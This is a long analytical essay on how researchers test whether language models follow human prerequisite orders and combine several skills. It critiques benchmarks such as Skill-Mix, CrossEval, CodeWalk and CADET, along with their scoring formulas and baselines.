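If a model's errors were unrelated to prerequisites, it would solve the prerequisites of the questions it gets right about as often as any other question, so both ratios would be close to its accuracy. The ratios are close to accuracy for the four most accurate models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved 84.0% of all questions and about 85% of the prerequisites. But the students' ratios are about 14 points above their accuracy. This comparison supports Cui and colleagues' claim better than the 48.2% figure does, though prerequisites may be easier or harder than the average question.

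The 48.2% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If Qwen3-Next's errors were independent, its chance of solving 16.4 prerequisites would be 0.925^16.4, or about 28%. 48.2% is well above that, which suggests that the model is more coherent than it would be by chance.

But the baseline is rough, because questions differ in how many prerequisites they have. If half of them had 1 prerequisite and half had 32, the average would still be about 16, but a model with independent errors would solve all prerequisites for 50% of the questions. Errors may also be concentrated in a few hard questions, whose effect depends on how many advanced questions have them as prerequisites. By this baseline, Mistral 7B, with an accuracy of 21.7%, should almost never solve all 16 prerequisites, but it solved all prerequisites for 8.2% of the advanced questions it answered correctly.

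The labels are another source of error. Cui and colleagues checked 400 of them by hand and found that 317 (79.3%) were correct. If labelling errors are independent, both questions in a pair have correct labels about 63% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the checked questions, which have an average of 7.7 prerequisites each. The students' figure rose to 81.6% and Qwen3-Next's to 55.7%, so the gap was almost unchanged. The rough baseline for 7.7 prerequisites is 0.925^7.7, or 55%, so the best model did no better than chance on the most reliable labels.

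### Whether the students faced the same test

The models answered all 4,118 questions, but probably no student did. A student's ratio can include only the prerequisites that the student attempted, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many there were. That number has little direct effect on the mean and pooled ratios, but it strongly affects the strict measure, because it is easier to get five questions right than sixteen.

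The table suggests that this is a serious problem. Qwen3-Next and the students have nearly the same pooled ratio, 93.9% and 93.6%, so that ratio can't explain the 25-point gap between them on the strict measure. If students attempted about five prerequisites per question and got each one right 93.6% of the time, they would get all five right 72% of the time, almost exactly the reported 72.7%. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next gives 73%. The headline gap between the students' 72.7% and Qwen3-Next's 48.2% may therefore reflect only the number of prerequisites each was tested on.

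The students' high ratios are harder to explain away. Part of the 14-point excess arises because strong students contribute more right answers than weak ones and also solve more prerequisites. Judging by the average accuracies that Cui and colleagues give for weak, middling and strong students, this accounts for only about 2 points. Lesson order could account for more. If students who failed the basics never reached the harder questions, the data would contain few cases of a student solving a hard question but not its prerequisites. Models have to answer every question, so this wouldn't raise their ratios. A fairer test would score each model only on the questions that a particular student had attempted.

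Labelling errors probably lower the students' scores more than those of the best models. A question wrongly labelled as a prerequisite is in effect a random question, and the students fail 20% of those, compared with 7.5% for Qwen3-Next.

### Prerequisites as examples, and overlap between models

Cui and colleagues also tested whether seeing solved prerequisite questions helps a model answer a harder one. They put three solved examples before each of 1,417 questions and varied how they chose the examples. Prerequisite examples raised Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy by 0.7 points, no more than random examples did, and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 0.6 points. Examples that tested the same concept or had similar wording helped most.

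They take this as a sign that models match patterns in the examples and don't build on prerequisite knowledge. But these models already solved more than 80% of the prerequisites, so they had nothing to learn from most of the examples. A student who can already add wouldn't get better at long division after seeing three sums either, and the experiment didn't test people for comparison. Looking only at questions whose prerequisites the model had failed would be more informative.

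Their last test asks whether models at least share an order of their own, in which a stronger model solves everything that a weaker one does. The knowledge overlap coefficient is

KOC = |K₁ ∩ K₂| / min(|K₁|, |K₂|),

the share of the weaker model's right answers that the stronger model also got right. By chance, this would equal the stronger model's accuracy, p, so they rescale it to (KOC − p) / (1 − p), which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete overlap. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38. In other words, GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91% of what Claude solved, when chance alone would give 85%. The open-weight models overlapped more with one another, perhaps because they share training data.

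The questions known to weak, middling and strong students overlapped almost completely, but the comparison with models favours the students. Cui and colleagues compared groups of thousands of students, and counted a question as known to a group if more than half of the group's answers were right. Averaging removes individual students' slips and peculiarities. If 55% of weak students can solve a question, more than half of the strong ones almost certainly can too. It would be fairer to compare pairs of individual students with pairs of individual models.

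### Whether human prerequisites should bind a model

Even a fair test matters only if models should follow the order in which people learn. Cui and colleagues argue that they should, because the logical steps in mathematical reasoning come from mathematics itself, not from human psychology. In their example, a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably memorised the product or matched a pattern.

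However, most adults have also memorised 3 × 3. They learned multiplication as repeated addition, but they no longer add to get the answer. People don't necessarily use two skills in the order they learned them, and a model that learned both from the same text may never have relied on one to learn the other.

Curriculum standards also mix two kinds of prerequisite, as Steiner and Hochweber point out in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026). Some are mathematically necessary, such as finding a straight line's slope and intercept in order to write its equation from a graph. Others only reflect the order a school has chosen. It isn't illogical for a model to solve a later question in that order but fail an earlier one, and Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example shows that even people can reach the same skill by different routes.

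A question on an advanced skill can be easier than a question on its prerequisite. For example, working out 3 × 3 is easier than adding six long numbers, although addition comes first in the curriculum. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason why even students sometimes solve an advanced question but miss a prerequisite one, along with lucky guesses and careless slips. They think the same result in a model is more likely to point to surface pattern matching, but the other explanations also apply to models.

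A model that solves an advanced question should most clearly be able to solve a prerequisite when its solution has to include that simpler step. If the prerequisite is only something people are taught first, failing it is poor evidence that the model memorised the advanced answer. The failure can still mislead users, though. A teacher who sees a model solve quadratic equations will probably not check whether it can solve linear ones, so the order in which people learn is the right standard for that teacher, whatever the reason the model departs from it.

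### Earlier tests of the same idea

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of coherence earlier, in models that are now several generations old. In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, they tested whether a model's background knowledge predicts its answers. For each question in a test of common sense, they took related facts from the ConceptNet database and turned them into yes/no questions, such as whether books are used for school. They added an equal number of false statements because some small models answered yes to nearly everything. The more background questions a model got right, the more confidently they predicted that it would get the main question right.

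The predictions were moderately good and generally improved with model size, up to 66 billion parameters. But the researchers scored them by average precision, which even for random predictions about equals the share of main questions the model gets right. The score therefore rises with accuracy whether or not the background knowledge matters. The background facts are also related to the main questions but not necessarily prerequisites for them. For example, a model doesn't have to know that trees grow on mountains to know that mountain peaks usually rise above the tree line.

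The questions in DepthQA are closer to real prerequisites. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) starts with 91 difficult college-level questions in science and mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo broke each one into up to four questions about procedures, and each of those into questions about basic facts and concepts, for a total of 1,571 questions at three depths. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the models' answers from 1 to 5.

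Forward discrepancy measures how much worse a model does on a question than on the simpler questions beneath it:

max(0, (average score on the simpler questions − score on this question) / 4).

Backward discrepancy measures how much worse a model does on a simple question than on the deeper questions that build on it, using the same formula with the deeper questions in place of the simpler ones. If a model scores 3 on a simple question and averages 4.5 on the deeper ones, its backward discrepancy on that question is 0.375. The researchers averaged only over cases where the comparison questions had a mean score above 4.

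Forward discrepancy was more common, as expected. Llama 3 8B showed it in 41% of cases, with an average size of 0.23, and showed backward discrepancy in 23% of cases, with a larger average size of 0.32. Some backward discrepancies occurred when the deeper question asked for an explanation and the simpler one asked for a calculation. For example, Llama 3 70B recalled a complex formula correctly but failed to apply it.

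The larger models had smaller discrepancies in both directions. Llama 3 70B had 0.05 forward and 0.04 backward, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 for Llama 2 7B. The formula accounts for some of this gap. It counts negative differences as zero, so random variation in the marks adds to the discrepancy in both directions instead of canceling out. A model that nearly always scores 5 has little room for such variation.

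The strictest of these tests, ConsisEval, avoids the dispute over curricula by pairing each easy question with a hard one that requires all the same steps or knowledge, and more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* One easy question gives the number of houses and the bedrooms in each, and asks for the total number of bedrooms. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. GPT-4 wrote the hard versions, and people selected and corrected them. The 732 pairs cover mathematics, programming and following instructions.

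The consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ),

where P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are its success rates on the easy and hard questions of pair i over repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves the easy question every time and the hard one 80% of the time in one pair, and 50% and 20% of the time in another. Its score is (0.8 + 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 90%.

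GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, which means it failed the easy question about 8% of the time when it solved the hard one. In programming it scored 88.1%, only slightly above its 85.5% accuracy on the easy questions. Solving the hard question therefore did little to predict whether it would solve the easy one, much as in the ETH data. Yang and colleagues estimated that an equally capable model could have scored 93.0% if it had failed on different questions.

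The mistakes Yang and colleagues describe were mostly what a cognitive diagnosis model would class as slips, meaning errors by a test-taker who has the skills. GPT-4 used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, counted from day 1 instead of day 0, or carried on calculating after it had reached the answer. The consistency score doesn't separate slips like these from missing prerequisites. A model that had mastered everything but had a 10% chance of slipping on each question would score 90%. They put human consistency at 100% in theory, leaving out carelessness, but didn't measure it. The ETH students, tested on looser prerequisites, solved about 94%.

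### Knowing what the prerequisites are

A model may be able to solve every prerequisite of a question without being able to name any of them, or the reverse. Naming them is more important for a system that plans lessons.

*K12-KGraph* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a map of the Chinese school curriculum. GPT-5.2 extracted concepts, skills and the links between them from 48 official mathematics and science textbooks, and experts checked all the links. The map contains 3,705 prerequisite links. Each question built from them presents a concept or skill with four options, and the model has to select all its prerequisites or all the skills that build directly on it.

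The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, selected exactly the right options 34.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 17.9% of the time, and random guessing would give 6.7%. These figures probably understate the models' knowledge. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and an error on any of the four options made the whole answer wrong. Some wrong options were also indirect successors of the concept, one step further on, so a model had to match the textbook's distinction between direct and indirect links. With partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 59.5 and random guessing 37.9. Even so, GPT-5.2 had drafted the map from the textbooks and did badly without them, so its success at extraction doesn't demonstrate knowledge of the curriculum.

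Steiner and Hochweber tested the same ability with newer models and used the outer fringe as the answer key. They took four small sets of tasks on linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 knowledge states in total. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were told which tasks a student had mastered and had to list all the tasks the student could learn next. In the five-concept example, the right answer for a student who has mastered addition and multiplication would be "subtraction and powers". An answer counted only if it included every task in the outer fringe and no others.

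| Information given to the models | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| The prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Every admissible knowledge state | 98.2% |

The models could therefore use a set of prerequisites almost perfectly but often failed to reproduce the set the researchers intended. Telling them to work out this set first made no clear difference, and on tasks about the slope of a line it lowered the score from 36% to 26%. The 61.3% score is slightly inflated because it includes students who had mastered everything, for whom all the models correctly recommended nothing. Without these students, the score would be about 58%.

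Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements. Steiner and Hochweber stress that their key describes one intended sequence, which may not be the only defensible one. They also note that once the prerequisites are known, a simple program can work out the next steps without a language model.

### Whether language models can build the graphs

Writing out prerequisites by hand is slow, so a model that could do it reliably would make all these tests much faster to create. Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, are optimistic that models can do this. They gave 13 models the names and descriptions of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of jobs and skills, and compared the prerequisites the models listed with those in the classification. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.835 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

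That scale measures how similar the two lists are in meaning, which is a weak test because it ignores which skills must come first. For machine learning, a list of topics that come after it might resemble the expert list nearly as closely as a list of topics that come before it. All 13 models scored between 0.811 and 0.835, but Le and Abel give no score for a deliberately wrong list, such as the prerequisites of a neighbouring skill. Their results show that models name relevant skills, but not that they correctly identify which skills depend on which.

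In *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, predicted which of more than 1,300 learning goals for children up to the age of ten depend on which others. Most of the predicted links ran from earlier school years to later ones, but a small fraction ran the other way. One made a science skill depend on an English skill from the following year. Checking the links against the order of the school years finds only errors that contradict that order, so it would miss a link from an earlier goal to a later, unrelated one.

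One wrong link can change the conclusion about a model. Suppose a graph for the five-concept example wrongly made powers a prerequisite of long division. A model that had mastered everything except powers would then seem to have learned long division without a prerequisite, although its knowledge is coherent. Predicted links are therefore good enough for a first draft of a graph, but not for judging a model until someone has checked them. The ETH researchers took their links from official standards and used a model only to label the questions, and about a fifth of those labels were wrong.

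## Tasks that need several skills at once

A model can have every skill a task requires and still fail the task. Chen and colleagues found an early example when they tested Codex for the paper that introduced HumanEval. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex for programs that performed several of them in a row. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, adding four operations would reduce the success rate to about a fortieth of its original value.

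Codex's overall score doesn't show this, because HumanEval does not sort its problems by the number of steps. According to the paper, a human programmer who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number of them. Codex also mixed up which operation applied to which variable. When asked to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it wrote a program that left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. Separate tests of adding, subtracting and multiplying would have missed that error.

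### Three rules for combining skills

An evaluator who knows a model's success rate on each part of a composite task can predict its success on the whole in three simple ways. If every part must succeed and errors are independent, the prediction is the product of the rates. If the weakest skill determines the result, it is the lowest rate. If strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, it is something like the average.

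| Success on each part | Multiply | Weakest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts at 95% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% and 50% | 45% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% and 60% | 54% | 60% | 75% |
| 100% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Several kinds of data could distinguish the rules in the table. When all parts are equally reliable, adding more of them lowers success only if the rates multiply. In the Codex experiment, success fell by a steady factor with each added step, which fits this rule if the model has a 33–50% chance of getting each further step right. For a model that is strong in one skill and weak in another, averaging predicts a higher score than the other two rules. The rules also differ in what they predict when one skill improves. Ten more points on the weaker skill add 9 points to the combined score if the rates multiply, 10 if the weaker skill sets the score, and 5 if the skills average.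 Ten more points on the stronger skill add 5, 0 and 5 points, respectively.

Ordinary benchmark results seldom show whether success on a task depends on the average of the success rates for its skills, their product, or the lowest of them. Most models are about equally good at the skills involved, so the lowest rate is close to the average. Psychologists call the averaging rule compensatory and the other two non-compensatory. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two kinds of rule led to quite similar estimates of people's skills. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) did find a difference when it fitted both kinds to language models' results on planning tasks. A non-compensatory statistical model with two abilities fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters, whereas a compensatory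 one with two abilities fitted hardly better than one with a single ability. This is evidence against compensation in planning, but it doesn't show whether the rates multiply or the weakest skill determines the result.

The truth may also lie between the rules. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use one formula that runs from averaging to the weakest link. For each skill, let m be the margin by which the model's capability exceeds the item's demand. The margins combine into

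z = −(1/τ) log(mean of e^(−τm)),

and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), leaving out a constant that shifts all items equally. When τ is near 0, z is the average margin. When τ is very large, z is the lowest margin. For a model with margins of 3 and −1, the chance of success is 73% under averaging, 42% with τ = 1 and 27% under the weakest link.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 by simulating 20 agents with known capabilities and checking how well their method recovered them. The average correlation between true and estimated capabilities was 0.84 with τ = 1, compared with 0.79 under averaging. That makes τ = 1 convenient for estimation, but the simulated agents followed whatever rule the researchers gave them, and the researchers leave open which rule real tasks follow.

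### Skill-Mix

Evaluators can also add skills to a task one at a time and see where a model fails. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. The model receives one random topic and k random skills, with definitions and examples of the skills, and must write a text of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all of them. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. Its duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground.

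A grading model awards one point for each skill, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. Each model gets three attempts at a combination, and the best one counts. These are the shares of combinations that earned full marks from GPT-4 as the grader:

| k | Possible combinations | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 505,000 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
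| 3 | 16.7 million | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 408 million | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 7.9 billion | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 127 billion | 29% | not tested | not tested |

The number of skills a model could combine before failing differed from model to model, and leaderboard positions did not predict it. Falcon 180B and Tigerbot 70B ranked above Llama 2 70B on the Open LLM Leaderboard but did worse on Skill-Mix overall. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers trained such models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests.

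GPT-4 used each skill less reliably when it had to combine more of them, so its success rate fell faster than it would have at a fixed rate per skill. When asked for two skills (k = 2), it showed about 96% of the requested skills. At that rate, it would show all six skills at k = 6 in 78% of cases, but it did so in only 29%. At k = 6 it showed only 84% of the requested skills, and 0.84⁶ is 35%, much closer to the actual result.

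The number of combinations also supports an argument that GPT-4 could not have memorised its answers. Let pₛ be the average share of sentences in the training data that show a given skill, pₜ the share on a given topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of training sentences with a particular combination is

pₛᵏ × pₜ × L.

Yu and colleagues estimated upper limits of 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, after removing the 17 most common skills. With these limits, the formula gives 0.07 for k = 5, so at most about 7% of the combinations should occur in the data. A stricter version of the test left out those common skills and gave no credit for skills that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12% of combinations, so at least two-fifths of its successes must have been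 new combinations. For k = 6, at most about 0.1% of combinations should occur in the data and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%, so nearly all its successes were new. For k = 4, the formula gives almost 5 occurrences per combination, so this argument can't show that any successes were new.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If that data were ten times as large as RedPajama, the argument would fail for k = 5 too but still hold for k = 6. The argument also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. It rules out copying a whole answer, but not assembling one from familiar phrases that each show one or two skills.

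### A theory of skills and texts

Skill-Mix grew out of a mathematical account of why larger models should get better at combining skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use a bipartite graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about the texts joined to that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about the texts joined to both.

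The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each text requires the same number of skills, and these are independent random draws from the full set.
- Simple multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text.
- Errors on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, the part of its error in predicting words that a perfect model would avoid.
- Excess loss falls with scale as the known scaling laws describe, roughly by half for each tenfold increase in model size and data.

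Arora and Goyal assume nothing about which texts the model gets wrong. Because the lines linking skills to texts are random, even the worst arrangement of errors can't concentrate them on many skills. Their theorem turns an overall error rate into statements of the form "at least 80% of skills fail on at most 16% of their texts".

Suppose a tenfold increase in scale halves a model's errors. If we join the test texts at random in twos and count a joined text as a failure when the model fails either half, the larger model fails on joined texts about as often as the smaller model did on single texts. Each joined text also contains random pairs of skills, so the theorem applies to pairs just as it did to single skills. The larger model should therefore be as good at pairs of skills as the smaller model was at single skills. After another tenfold increase, a model should be that good at groups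 of four.

The multiplication rule gives nearly the same answer as the theorem when errors are rare. With a 4% error rate per skill, two skills together fail 7.8% of the time, and halving the per-skill rate lowers this to 4.0%. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it does assume that skills are combined at random. In real texts, legal reasoning occurs with legal vocabulary far more often than with cooking. Because the theorem's guarantee covers only most combinations, a model can still fail completely on some of them, and those may be the ones a user needs.

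### CrossEval and the weakest link

Skill-Mix combines small skills that rarely occur together in practice, while *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests broader abilities in combinations that users often ask for. Its benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven single capabilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long documents) and seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning. A two-level taxonomy divides these into 76 broad categories and 332 narrower ones. One broad category under long documents with coding, for example, is debugging a whole code repository.

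Annotators wrote or translated 100 prompts for each of the 14 capabilities and capability pairs, 1,400 in all. Each prompt had three sample answers, and two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. GPT-4o then used these 8,400 ratings as a guide to score the answers of 17 models, and the researchers converted the average scores to a scale of 1 to 100.

In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two individual capabilities differed by more than 3 points. Its score on tasks combining them was lower than both in 38 of these cases, and between the two but closer to the lower one in the other 20. This is strong evidence that a stronger capability does not fully compensate for a weaker one. The results fit a strict weakest-link rule less well than the paper's title suggests, because that rule predicts a combined score equal to the weaker capability's, and most were lower.

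Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve one capability at a time. They had GPT-4o write a list of guiding principles for the tested model's instructions and refine it 100 times, based on that model's results on CrossEval. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. Principles for images raised its image score by 3.7 points and its score on tasks that need both skills by 4.6. Principles for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered its image score by 1.0 and its score on the combined tasks by 3.5.

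This didn't work for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was also weaker at images. The image principles raised its image score by 6.2 points, but its score on tasks that need both skills fell by 0.1. Its reasoning score had dropped by 3.3 points and become the lower of the two. The weakest-link rule still predicts a gain, because this lower score was 3.1 points above the lower score before the change. Zhong and colleagues report that the combined score followed the weaker capability in nine of the ten cases where one capability rose and the other fell. The principles came from results on the same benchmark, so some of the gains may come from matching how GPT-4o scores answers.

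### Whether graders or harder prompts cause the drop

A lower score on a pair of skills does not prove that combining them is what makes the task hard. The grader may be stricter with complicated answers, or the prompts may be harder.

Scores depend on the grader. In CrossEval, scores for pairs of capabilities clustered slightly below the score for the weaker capability when GPT-4o was the judge, and slightly above it when Claude was. The finding that most pairs score below both capabilities may therefore depend on using GPT-4o as the judge, although both judges scored the pairs close to the weaker capability. In Skill-Mix, Llama 2 70B got full marks on 28% of combinations at k = 2 when GPT-4 graded it, but on 90% when it graded itself. Human graders are not a reliable standard either, since five researchers who graded a sample differed from one another by more than their average differed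 from GPT-4.

CrossEval's scores suggest that the choice of prompts also affects the results. Its prompts for Spanish with reasoning are translations of its reasoning prompts, and the 17 models scored on average only 1.6 points lower on them than on the originals. Five models scored higher. The prompts for long documents with coding were new, and the models scored on average 9.5 points lower on them than on coding alone. Finding a fault in a large repository may be harder than working in Spanish. But annotators also relied on judgement to give every capability the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts, so a "hard" repository problem may differ in difficulty from a "hard" problem on a single page.

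### Composite tasks on current models

Tests from late 2026 avoid much of this doubt by combining tasks that are also tested separately and checking the results with ordinary programs. Current models still succeed less often when the tasks are combined, but the drop does not always match what the weakest-link rule predicts.

In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of software projects for moments when two or three known bugs were present together, each sharing a file with another. The model sees which tests fail and has to make them all pass.

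| Model | 1 bug | 2 bugs | 3 bugs | 3 bugs if rates multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |

The multiplication rule describes the weakest model well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, all three rules predict 100%, so its 21-point shortfall must come from something that single bugs do not test. One fix may disturb code that another depends on, and the model also has to work out how many separate causes are making the tests fail.

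Fang and colleagues call a failure "interference" if the model had fixed each of the bugs separately. Interference made up 8% of failures for Qwen, 39% for Kimi and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last figure had to be 100% because GPT-5.6 Sol had fixed every bug separately, so the drop in its success rate from 100% on single bugs to 78.6% on combined bugs is better evidence.

The gap was wider when models had to complete formal proofs that programs work correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of single functions but only 35% of chains of three, compared with the 83% expected if success on each function were independent. No model completed any chain of ten. In a chain, the proof for each function must also establish what the next function relies on.

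In other settings, combining tasks can lower scores only slightly. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 546 single edits to Microsoft Word documents and 96 requests that combined several edits. Claude Opus 5 completed 87.5% of the single edits and 84.4% of the combined requests. The combined requests contained 3.3 edits on average, so it would have completed only about 64% of them if each edit had failed independently at the single-edit rate. Its errors were evidently not spread evenly over all edits, and the combined requests may have used more of the edits it could do. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 had similar scores on single edits, 57.9% and 58.2%, which hid a larger gap on combined requests, where they scored 49.0% and 39.6%.

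Three people who took the same test also did worse on combined tasks. Their score fell from 85.2% to 69.4%, a larger drop than most of the agents had, so the decline is not unique to language models.

The way steps are combined matters as well as how many there are. *Composition Collapse* (2026) looked only at cases where a model had already shown it knew the separate facts. Among questions with the same number of steps, failure rates differed by up to 66 percentage points between question types. Putting events in chronological order was the hardest type, and Qwen3 failed 93% of the four-step questions of this kind. A model that did better than another on one type could do worse on a different type, so no single number of steps marks the limit of a model's ability.

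Showing a model examples of separate skills does not reliably help it combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that examples of simple tasks could lower open models' scores on the task that combined them.

The most extreme failures come from an artificial experiment. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught small models separate operations on strings of digits, such as moving every digit one place to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was a short block of learned numbers placed before the input, and the model itself was not changed. When a model had to apply two skills in a single run, average accuracy was at most 6.4%. When it applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in a separate run, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. For all 27 ordered pairs of skills, accuracy in a single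 run was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate success rates.

Skills that a model learns in ordinary training are probably less fragile, since these blocks had never been trained together. When the researchers trained a skill alongside particular partner blocks, the typical accuracy of the combination rose to 98% on the smallest model. It fell back to 13% when they swapped in other blocks that performed the same operations, although each replacement worked at least 90% of the time on its own.

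## Finding the failing step by changing what the model is given

When a model fails at both subtraction and long division, its test results alone don't show whether the first failure causes the second. To find out, an evaluator can give the model the correct subtraction results and see whether it can then finish the division.

Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 subtractions and 30 of 100 long divisions right. When given the correct subtraction results, the first model gets 85 of the divisions right and the second gets 35. Subtraction errors caused most of the first model's wrong answers, while most of the second model's have another cause.

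### Changing one thing at a time

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used such an experiment to explain why models make more errors late in a long task. Each model had a table of common words and their numbers. Every turn, it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B almost never failed the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

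Late errors tended to follow earlier ones, but the conversation had also grown longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as they put more errors into the history, so earlier errors do cause later ones. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason before answering.

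Researchers were repairing single steps before today's language models existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned images with three programs. The first listed what was in the image, the second wrote 500 possible captions from the list, and the third chose the best one. Paid workers corrected one program's output at a time, and the rest of the system then ran as usual. Correcting the first program's output improved the system by 18%, the second's by 3% and the third's by 27%, although the system's designers had expected the first program to matter more than the third.

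Some correct fixes made the caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the list. The second program then rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and described a person instead.

### How CADET supplies and withholds steps

An evaluator can put the answer to a step into a language model's prompt, even though the model has no separate programs whose output the evaluator could replace. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) does this with CADET, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Stanford. CADET tests multimodal models, which accept images and videos as well as text. All of its tasks involve images or videos, so its results may not carry over to tasks that use only text.

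CADET has ten tasks, such as adding up dice, finding the exit of a maze and explaining what caused an event in traffic. It splits them into 46 unit tasks, each testing one capability. Each task has a graph, with an arrow from one unit task to another if the second needs information from the first. In the dice task, the final sum depends on finding the dice, recognising their faces and counting the dots.

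Annotators prepared more than 33,000 questions on the unit tasks, with a correct and an incorrect answer for each. An evaluator can then put every prerequisite in one of three states:

- **Correct (1):** the prompt includes the prerequisite question and its right answer, sometimes with a box or path drawn on the image.
- **Incorrect (0):** the prompt includes the question and a wrong answer.
- **Left alone (∅):** the prompt includes neither.

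A model's natural capability (NC) on a unit task is its success rate with all prerequisites left unchanged. Its intrinsic capability (IC) is its success rate with all of them correct, and its resilience capability (RC) is its success rate with all of them incorrect. The difference IC − NC is how much the model gains from correct prerequisites, and 1 − IC is the error rate that remains even then. In the opening example, the first model has an NC of 0.30 and an IC of 0.85 on long division, if subtraction is the only prerequisite.

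### The N-score and S-score

Two further measures apply to a single prerequisite. The S-score, for sufficiency, is the share of failures that a model avoids when it receives only that prerequisite:

S = (accuracy with only this one supplied − accuracy with none) / (1 − accuracy with none).

The N-score, for necessity, is the share of successes that the model loses when it receives every prerequisite except that one:

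N = (accuracy with all supplied − accuracy with all but this one) / accuracy with all supplied.

Negative values count as 0 in both.

In the paper's main example, a model must put several camera views in chronological order. It succeeds 27% of the time unaided and 65% when the prompt supplies the second unit task, estimating the viewpoint. The S-score is therefore (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.52. To illustrate the N-score, suppose accuracy were 80% with all five prerequisites and 60% without the viewpoint. The N-score would be (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 0.25.

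The scores adapt two quantities from research on causation. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a cause would have produced an outcome in a case where both were absent. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, in a case where both were present. Courts face the question of necessity when they decide whether an exposure is to blame for a person's disease.

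Success rates alone don't determine either probability. Out of 100 attempts at the camera task, 27 succeed unaided and 65 succeed with the viewpoint supplied. If the help never makes a successful attempt fail, it fixes 38 of the 73 failures, or 52%. If it makes 7 successes fail, it must fix 45 failures (62%) to reach the same total. If it makes all 27 fail, it must fix 65 (89%). The S-score is based on the lowest of these rates, 52%, so it is a lower bound.

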